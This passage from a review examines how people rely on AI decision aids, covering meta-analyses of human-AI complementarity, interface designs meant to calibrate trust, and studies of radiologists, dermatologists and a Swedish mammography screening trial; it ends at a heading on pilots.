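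She follows the AI slightly too often, but that accounts for only a sixth of what she loses. Her 78% accuracy is about what she would get by following it on 12 scans of each kind, as if she saw no difference between them. She needs to know that the AI struggles with surgical patients, and just advising her to trust it less would be a mistake. If she cut back to the ideal number of 20 scans but still chose equally from both kinds, her accuracy would fall to 77%.

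Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

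Their method also accounts for how much each choice matters. If the AI and the user are equally likely to be right about a case, the method records no loss whichever judgement the user follows. Researchers can also replace accuracy with the harm each error does, so that a missed tumour counts for more than a needless biopsy.

It is hard to work out what the ideal decision-maker would know. In the example, the scans fall into two kinds. In a real experiment every case may be unique, and if researchers treat each one as its own kind, the ideal decision-maker will be right whenever either answer is right. The user is then blamed, as before, for failing to foresee the outcome. Guo and colleagues did their main calculations this way, as an upper limit on what was possible. They then repeated them with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

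The method also requires the user to make a first judgment, and it doesn't suit answers such as drug doses, where the user might settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. Benk and Sokol's objection to calibrated trust, that the decision problem may not be settled, also applies here. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the shorter path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is injured. If researchers scored only whether the hiker picked the shorter path, they would count following the AI as correct.

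### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Guo's baseline, the better of the user and the AI working alone, is also the usual test of complementarity. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied it to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Their October 2026 update on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on an almost entirely different set of studies. The results are in units of Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

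| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the two together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The update excludes the simpler predictive models that dominated the earlier studies, so the problem has persisted despite better technology.

The average conceals a sharp split. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study:

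| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That seems right for the birds, because nobody could get from 81% to 90% by following a weaker adviser at random. But part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to favour their own answers, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. This habit protects a person from bad advice when she is the better judge, and she still gains from any good advice she takes, but it makes her less accurate when the AI is better.

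Results also varied by type of task. Combinations showed a loss on decisions between fixed options (−0.27), the type most relevant to diagnosis, and a gain on creating content (+0.19) that was not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

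Neither analysis can predict how a particular hospital would fare, because results varied widely between experiments. The update used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers describe their checks, on 30 papers at each stage, as small. When they left out the most unusual experiments, the shortfall against the better of the two remained but shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

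Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest may show that AI helps people, but they can't show whether people using the AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

### When the AI is nearly always better

That omission matters more as AI outperforms people on more tasks, because almost any way of using a much better AI will improve on the person alone. Complementarity also becomes harder to achieve. If an AI is right in 99% of cases and a doctor in 75%, with two possible answers and unrelated errors, they will disagree in 2,550 of 10,000 cases. The AI will be right in 2,475 of those and the doctor in 75.

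Now suppose that when the doctor and the AI disagree, she gives way in 96% of the cases where the AI is right and stands firm in 80% of those where it is wrong. Although both of Schemmer's rates are high, she corrects 60 of the AI's errors and introduces 99 of her own, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 139. To improve on this AI, she would have to be more likely right than wrong whenever she overrode it, which may mean overriding it very rarely.

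This doesn't prove that she should leave the decision to the AI. If the 60 errors she corrects would each have killed a patient, and the 99 she introduces each lead to an unnecessary blood test, she prevents far more harm than she causes. For high-stakes decisions, complementarity should therefore mean that the doctor and the AI together cause less harm than either would alone. Accuracy is a rough substitute for this measure when all errors are about equally serious. An AI that is better on average may also be worse than the doctor for some recognisable group of patients, as in the surgical example. A doctor who overrides it only for that group can still improve on it.

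The hospital may also have no choice about involving her. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the human-AI team with the person alone can be useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But comparing the team with the AI alone is still worthwhile, because it shows how much better or worse decisions are with a person in charge. If the AI alone would make fewer serious errors, the hospital should at least look at which of the AI's recommendations people are rejecting.

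### Is trust worth measuring separately?

If reliance can be measured this precisely, researchers may not need to measure trust as well. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers already measure them in largely the same way. Researchers typically make an AI more or less trustworthy and observe how often people follow it. A finding about "calibrated trust" from such a study is little more than a finding about reliance.

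A separate trust rating adds very little to an assessment of how well people and an AI decide together, because researchers can't check the rating against the AI's accuracy. Ratings are more useful for predicting whether people will adopt a tool. Trust predicted adoption or continued use in several of the studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed, though this is evidence about the confidence goal.

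Researchers can measure trust more usefully by asking for it as a probability. They could ask the radiologist in Guo's framework, "When you and the AI disagree about a scan like this one, how often is the AI right?" The true answers are 90% for routine scans and 25% for surgical ones, or about 58% overall.

If she says 58% for both kinds, her trust is right on average but doesn't vary with the case, and showing her the AI's record on surgical patients would probably help. If she says 90% and 25% but still follows the AI equally often on both, she already knows what that record shows. Perhaps she is too rushed to consider which kind of scan she has, or afraid of being blamed if she wrongly overrides the AI. Her decisions would look the same whichever answer she gave, so the hospital couldn't identify the problem from any measure of reliance.

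## Interface designs that aim at calibrated trust

A user may follow an AI in the wrong cases because she doesn't know where it fails, accepts its answers without much thought, or misjudges her own ability. Designers have tried showing users the AI's record or its reasons, making them slow down, and training them beforehand. Most tests of these designs have used novices.

### The AI's record on similar cases

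An interface can show how often the AI has been right on past cases like the current one. A radiologist looking at a small child's X-ray might see that the AI has been right 90% of the time overall but only 70% for children under five. These figures are based on the AI's past results, unlike a confidence score, which comes from the model's own calculations.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that showed the AI's accuracy on cases similar to the one being judged. The 272 participants read census details about Californians, such as their age, education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000. They practised on 10 cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning the right answer after every case. The AI was right on 80% of the cases. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict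 the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted the Californians into groups through a series of questions about them, and the interface showed the AI's accuracy for the current person's group.

The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four errors where its confidence and its record on similar cases were both misleadingly high, and four where both were suitably low. The last two columns of the table give the odds that participants accepted the AI's wrong answers, relative to people who saw only its answer.

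| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following errors, signals high | Odds of following errors, signals low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Answer and AI confidence | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more often but barely improved their decisions. People had little to gain because the AI was only two points more accurate than people working alone, and the feedback already showed everyone roughly how often the AI was right. Stating overall accuracy may help more when an AI is much better or worse than its users, as it was in Bhattacharya's lie detection experiment.

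People shown either kind of case-by-case information were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but they also followed the AI's errors more readily when the number beside those errors was high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for doctors from a 272-person study that matches the 2025 one. It says that showing people the AI's record on similar cases improved their decisions, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results support a weaker claim. Confidence scores helped at least as much, and when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its record on similar cases were more likely to follow it than people who saw only its answer. They were less likely to do so than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance. None of the participants were selected for medical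 expertise.

The experiment also couldn't test such a record in the situation where it may be most useful, when an AI is 95% confident about a kind of patient it usually gets wrong. Behzad and colleagues used only cases in which the record and the confidence score were both above 80% or both below it.

Designers can also describe an AI's weak spots in words. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that such descriptions improved accuracy on some tasks, partly because people relied on the AI more in the cases the descriptions didn't cover. That is reasonable if the AI is good at those cases, but it means an overall gain in accuracy doesn't prove that users avoided the errors they were warned about.

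These displays take little of users' time, and Behzad's participants rated the AI about the same whichever version they saw. Most of the work falls to the hospital, which has to record outcomes and collect enough of them for each group of patients.

### Explanations that users can check

Many interfaces give reasons for the AI's answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify that answer. If the explanation for a reported pneumothorax is that a thin line runs parallel to the chest wall with no lung markings beyond it, the radiologist can look for the line. A heatmap that colours the top of the lung shows her which part of the image influenced the model, but not what the model found there. A sentence such as "the appearance is consistent with a pneumothorax" doesn't name any feature she can check.

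*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on students from science and engineering courses. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model. They could revise their answer at each stage.

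| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, so a developer who asked users only how sure they felt would conclude that the explanation was the useful part.

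The other two experiments compared different kinds of support, with 20 students in each group. One used visual puzzles and the other logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Every student with AI support saw ten problems, and the AI was wrong on four. The table shows how often students followed the AI when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Task and support | Followed correct answers | Corrected errors | Joint accuracy |
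|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions, AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 30 errors and students who saw written explanations corrected 13, but each group had only 80 chances to correct an error. Across all the groups with AI support, the differences in error correction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and joint accuracy didn't differ significantly either. The probabilities and the written explanations also came from different models, which made different mistakes. The result is worth testing in a larger experiment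 before designers rely on it to choose an interface.

The result was much clearer on the law questions, where students who saw the AI's explanations were more accurate than every other group and were the only ones to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors, so the explanations didn't simply make them more trusting.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A student can compare each step of an argument with the text of the question, but to check a sentence about shapes she has to translate it back into a picture. The explanations of the puzzles may also have been worse, since the language model had trouble counting shapes and the researchers sometimes had to give it the counts. On the law questions, the probabilities were a poor guide because the model often assigned high probabilities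 to its wrong answers. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these reasons mattered most.

The researchers picked four questions that the AI had answered incorrectly before the experiment. Even with the best explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's errors. A stronger model's remaining errors might come with arguments that are harder to fault.

The interface can also give users evidence to examine. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a design that retrieves other X-rays with the same label as the AI's diagnosis. If the AI's answer is pneumothorax, the doctor sees confirmed examples and judges whether her patient's image resembles them. Clinicians became more accurate with this design, particularly radiologists with low confidence in their decision. Comparing images takes time, so it makes sense that the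 design helped most when radiologists had a reason to compare them.

The wording of advice also matters. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged whether claims were true before and after receiving advice in different rhetorical styles. Accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points with a style called scaffold explanation, 18 points with wording that triggered distrust, and 10 points with an alternative framing of the claim. A developer trying to make users feel sure would be unlikely to choose wording that triggers distrust, even though it produced the second-largest gain.

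### Making users stop and think

Even a good explanation doesn't help users who don't read it, so some interfaces make it harder to accept advice automatically, for example by asking users to record their own answer first or to wait before submitting a decision. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing* designs. Later researchers cite an influential 2021 test by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that these designs reduce over-reliance.

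Asking users to answer before they see the AI's advice should help because it shows them when they disagree with the AI, but it gives them no new information about who is right. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged possible skin cancers before seeing an AI's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% after they saw the prediction, but remained below the AI's. Average accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. Even after answering first, participants couldn't tell which advice to reject.

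Forced deliberation may work better for experts than for novices. A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a mole could use the extra time to recall similar patients or take a second look, while a novice may have nothing to think about. But deliberation could also make experts defend their first answer more stubbornly.

### Responding to the user's trust

Interrupting every decision wastes effort on cases the user would have handled well anyway. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested interrupting people only when their trust in the AI was very high or very low. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed simulated patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

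Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then changed what people saw according to their last rating:

- At 4 or below, the interface showed a few sentences in support of the AI's answer, and users had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.
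- At 9 or 10, it showed one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Decisions became 8–20% more accurate at those moments. These figures cover only cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI. The gains from counter-explanations were smaller when the researchers included disagreements at every level of trust.

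Showing the same explanations every time was less effective. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see more misleading ones, and so stop believing any of them.

For laypeople, a ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when it came after the advice and only at moments of high trust. Showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking didn't help when trust was low. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would lose about 17 minutes to a ten-second pause on every scan, but only about three if a fifth of the scans had a pause.

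Two problems limit the design's practical use. Users had to report their trust after every case, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour. The interface also gave users reasons to doubt the AI when their trust was high, regardless of how accurate the AI was. The AIs in the main experiments were right 71% or 64% of the time, so a trust rating of 10 was probably too high. But for an AI that is right 99% of the time, a 10 would be about appropriate, and reasons to doubt it would mostly mislead users.

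Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, decide whether to intervene based on the gap between how much a user relies on the AI and how reliable it is. Participants saw 60 images of distorted characters and decided whether to read each one themselves or hand it to an AI. A separate model used each person's history to predict how likely they were to hand over the next image if they saw the AI's confidence and if they didn't.

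Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of reading an image correctly, and a user has a 90% chance of handing the image to the AI when she can't see its confidence. If seeing the confidence lowers her chance to 40%, the gap between her chance of relying on the AI and its chance of being correct shrinks from 60 points to 10, so the display is worth showing. If she would hand over the image only 35% of the time without the display, the gap is already 5 points and she doesn't need it.

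In a test with 52 people, hiding the AI's confidence in this selective way didn't noticeably worsen their choices. When the researchers hid it at random, choices got worse as people saw it less often. The data on random hiding came from an earlier round of collection, so the comparison is weaker than if people had been assigned to the two groups at the same time.

Fukuchi and Yamada want fewer displays partly because people stop noticing information that is always displayed. They cite an experiment in which a permanent reliability indicator did not change over-reliance, but an additional signal at the right moment did. In high-stakes work, it would be safer to leave the AI's confidence on the screen and use the model's prediction of the user's choice only to decide when to draw attention to it. These predictions were correct about 82% of the time at best, so a system that used them to decide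 when to hide the AI's confidence would sometimes hide it from a user who needed it.

### Training self-confidence

A user can know exactly how reliable an AI is and still override it wrongly because she thinks too highly of her own answer. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's self-confidence directly. They first compared three exercises on 241 people who predicted incomes without any AI:

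- *Think the opposite* asked them, before they stated their confidence, which details favoured the other answer and why they might be wrong.
- *Betting* let them stake up to ten coins, worth five cents in total, on each prediction.
- *Feedback* gave them 20 practice cases. After each one, they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

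| Exercise | Accuracy | Calibration | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Better | Better | More demanding and complex |
| Betting | Better | No clear change | No worse |
| Feedback | Better | Better | No worse, but took extra time |

The researchers chose feedback for a further experiment, in which 117 people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. People who had completed the feedback session were better calibrated and made more accurate final decisions than people who hadn't. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice about as often.

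Much of the improvement came before the AI was involved. Trained participants were already right 78% of the time on their own, and the AI's advice didn't raise their accuracy significantly. Unlike the other group, they had practised on 20 cases with known answers, so they may have learned to predict incomes better. This could also explain why the session improved calibration but the feedback that Martin and Mandel tested did not. Someone can learn from practice how education relates to income, but learning one city's population doesn't help much in estimating another's.

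Training also had the side effect of making participants more likely, when they disagreed with the AI, to side with whichever of them was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but increased them when it was misleading. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking an AI's calibration before training its users. Even when both percentages are calibrated, simply comparing them can lead users to the wrong side, as the earlier pneumothorax example showed.

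The feedback could be improved, because it labeled any confident error as overconfidence, which a single case can't show. The chart at the end is fairer.

Feedback on the correct answer may also explain part of other designs' success, since participants in the studies by Behzad's and Srinivasan's groups received it after every case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people start with high trust in language models and need such feedback before they rely less on a failing one. A hospital could provide it in a practice session on old scans, where a radiologist could learn how often she is right, how often the AI is right, and on which patients they differ.

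### Help now or skill later

A display that helps people make good decisions with an AI may be a poor way to teach them to judge for themselves. In the white blood cell experiment from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, one group of novices saw the AI's well-calibrated probabilities, another saw overly cautious ones, and a third saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast". Only the novices who saw the overly cautious probabilities were better calibrated when they later worked alone. The AI was right about 94% of the time, so its well-calibrated probabilities were mostly extreme, with more than 80% of the cells given at most 10% or at least 90%.

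All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The researchers think calibration differed because novices start out much too confident. An AI whose confidence is nearly always high, even justifiably, doesn't show them how much doubt is appropriate. The cautious AI's confidence was about as high as the novices' own performance justified.

These novices mainly learned to be less certain overall, so telling them they were too sure might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this. Watching the same cautious AI could make an underconfident expert's calibration worse. The final test took place in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

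Understating an AI's confidence to help a trainee learn can make her current decisions worse. Suppose half of all cells are blasts, the rest are harmless, and the trainee's errors are unrelated to the AI's. She is 80% sure that a cell is harmless, and her confidence is well calibrated. The AI says it is a blast, with a 92% chance of being right. If the display shows 92%, she can work out that her own answer has only a 26% chance of being right, and she should switch. If it shows a cautious 70%, she will put that chance at 63% and keep her answer.

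Vodrahalli and colleagues, in contrast, found that exaggerating an AI's confidence helped, because people then followed good advice more often. So designers might need to overstate an AI's confidence to improve the decisions people make with it now, but understate the same AI's confidence to improve a novice's later judgment. Neither distortion is a good default for a doctor who needs to know how likely the AI is to be right.

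The researchers say their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. They want its calibrated probability to remain available, and any altered version to be openly labelled and used only for teaching. A hospital could follow this advice by using the cautious display in practice sessions and the calibrated one when treating patients. The practice sessions would be worth the time for trainees who will later have to work without the AI or catch its mistakes, but would matter less for those who will always have the AI and only need to know when to follow it.

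### Designs that users prefer

Calibration conflicts most clearly with what users prefer when a design requires effort on every case. Ma's participants tended to like thinking of the opposite answer less than the other exercises, even though it improved their calibration. Ma and colleagues note that earlier work on cognitive forcing also found a worse user experience.

People may also fail to notice that they need help. In Ma's study, the participants who did no exercise had the worst-calibrated self-confidence, yet they considered it more appropriate than the participants who thought of the opposite or received feedback considered theirs. They would have had little reason to say yes if a developer had asked whether to add an exercise.

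But users sometimes prefer the better design. In the law experiment by Cohen and colleagues, users gave the AI's explanations the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and also made the best decisions with them. On the visual puzzles, students rated the probabilities clearest, and those who saw them corrected the most errors, though not significantly more. Ma's feedback session improved calibration without making the experience worse. Giving users something they can check, or training them before they start, may therefore avoid much of the resistance that constant interruptions provoke.

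Users' preferences also affect how much a design helps in practice. Suppose an exercise raises accuracy by six points when doctors do it properly, but they find it so tedious that they do so in only 40% of cases. It then adds 2.4 points overall, less than a practice session that adds three points and that everyone completes. Making the exercise compulsory may not help much, because a doctor can type the same few words for every patient.

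Some decisions justify imposing a design that users dislike. If considering the opposite takes one unit of effort per case and prevents one error in every 50 cases, it is worthwhile whenever an error does more than 50 units of harm. A surgeon choosing which kidney to remove should probably have to do it, even if it is annoying, but a doctor choosing between two similar skin creams should not.

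## Evidence and rules in medicine, aviation and the military

Most of the experiments so far used novices, who lost little by getting the task wrong. Studies of professionals, whose mistakes at work can harm people, have found both over-reliance and under-reliance, sometimes within the same specialty.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

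| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists still got most of the images wrong in those cases. Over the 40 images, these rates work out to about 62% accuracy for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying every one.

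The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The ten perfect suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the later ones.

A newer mammography study suggests that wrong AI advice can affect where radiologists look. A confidence score beside the AI's answer can't help them weigh evidence they haven't looked at. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's prompts missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

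Experts may find false alarms easier to resist, because the AI marks something they can examine. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each of these groups contributed only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts.

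### Experts who give good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment whose data Martin analysed. The radiologists saw the patient's clinical history for some of the X-rays, but the AI never saw it. The participating radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so they probably took the experiment about as seriously as their ordinary work.

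The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18% but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their judgments closer to the expert panel's.

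Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists also treated the two opinions as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

These mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 50%. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent evidence, her estimate will rise to 90%. If she gives that evidence only half its weight (on the log-odds scale), her estimate will still rise to 75%. In that second case, she has both underweighted the AI and moved too far towards a diagnosis.

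Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is better to give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. They also calculate that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI support if radiologists can correctly combine the AI's opinion with their own. So training is worth trying before a hospital gives up on joint decisions.

Dermatologists seem even harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 1,384 cases in which they were initially wrong and the AI was right. They switched to the right answer in only 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases they were initially right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487 (86%). The paper interprets this as a sign that professionals need to be convinced of such systems' value. That is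 a fair conclusion if only accuracy is considered, since the dermatologists ended up right in 626 of these 1,953 cases and would have been right in 1,384 if they had always followed the AI.

But the same figures show little sign that the dermatologists could tell when the AI was right. They abandoned 14% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. Persuading them to follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy in this study without helping them recognise its mistakes.

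The same people can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. Dratsch's radiologists usually erred when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they also rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions. Telling them to trust the AI more, or less, would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

### What happens to clinicians' confidence

Few studies measure enough to show whether clinicians' confidence is justified. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their attitudes to the AI and their response to its advice. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of risky decisions, none of which formally analyzed calibration.

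In several recent studies, AI raised clinicians' confidence more clearly than their accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI system with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Average confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69 among junior clinicians and from 3.51 to 3.73 among senior ones, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. The paper presents this as a strength, because clinicians could check the system's reasoning and so "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". Checking justifies confidence if it catches errors, but catching errors should also improve accuracy. With only 16 clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, so it doesn't prove that the extra confidence was unfounded.

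Similarly, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but that their confidence didn't reflect the difference. Their confidence was somewhat higher with AI than without, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). The developers now plan to make calibration a central design goal and show the model's certainty beside its answer.

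The mammography residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues changed their confidence about twice as often as their classification. However, nobody reread the images without AI, so a second look alone may explain some of the changes.

Other results are more encouraging. In the brain tumour study described earlier, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, confidence became a much better guide to accuracy when the radiologists and the AI model supported each other. Only two of the 11 radiologists had reached the range the researchers considered ideal when working alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students became slightly more confident with a made-up AI's help, but they were still most confident about the ear condition they diagnosed most accurately.

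Clinicians' confidence in their own judgment before they get any advice also matters, because they have to weigh it against the AI's. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared clinicians' confidence in parts of their notes with independent ratings of how complete those parts were. Primary care physicians were overconfident, and their confidence didn't predict the ratings. The confidence of nurse practitioners and physician assistants was lower and tracked the ratings better. Martin found that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others who were about as accurate without it.

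Doctors should sometimes be much more confident when they use AI. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to use internet search alone or with an AI that suggests possible diagnoses. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the AI. Doctors whose accuracy rose that much but who felt no surer would be underconfident, unless they had already been overconfident.

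### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help professionals comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The radiologists also had the AI's output to help them decide. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this cut their reading work by 44% without a significant rise in false positives.

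Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The detection percentages also depend on *interval cancers*, which come to light between screenings and count as missed. Together, these figures imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.8 in the standard group. That 12% reduction wasn't statistically significant. Even without it, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the detection percentage to about 78%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers is a benefit only if they would have done harm. Most of the extra ones were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes as a sign of benefit.

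The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists' confidence was justified. They could have been far too sure about mammograms with low scores and still found more cancers overall, because the AI directed second readings to the women most likely to need them. The trial also tested the scores and the advice together, so it can't separate their effects. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting mammograms by risk may itself change how readily radiologists flag an abnormality, because they know some groups contain more cancers.

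A hospital can also use AI without letting it influence a radiologist's first opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this approach better than conventional screening, although it doesn't save radiologists' time.

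### Trust after two years of use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

The drop in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it. If 85% of its positive findings were correct throughout, a perfect radiologist would reject the other 15%. Rejecting 30% would mean rejecting at least 15 correct findings in every 100, and rejecting 12% would mean accepting at least three wrong ones. The radiologists would have gone from trusting the AI too little to trusting it slightly too much, but their decisions would still have improved.

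Patient mortality didn't change, and each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled without slowing diagnosis. This is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether individual readings were right. The average also hides large differences between radiologists, some of whom rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them.

### Pilots and changing confidence

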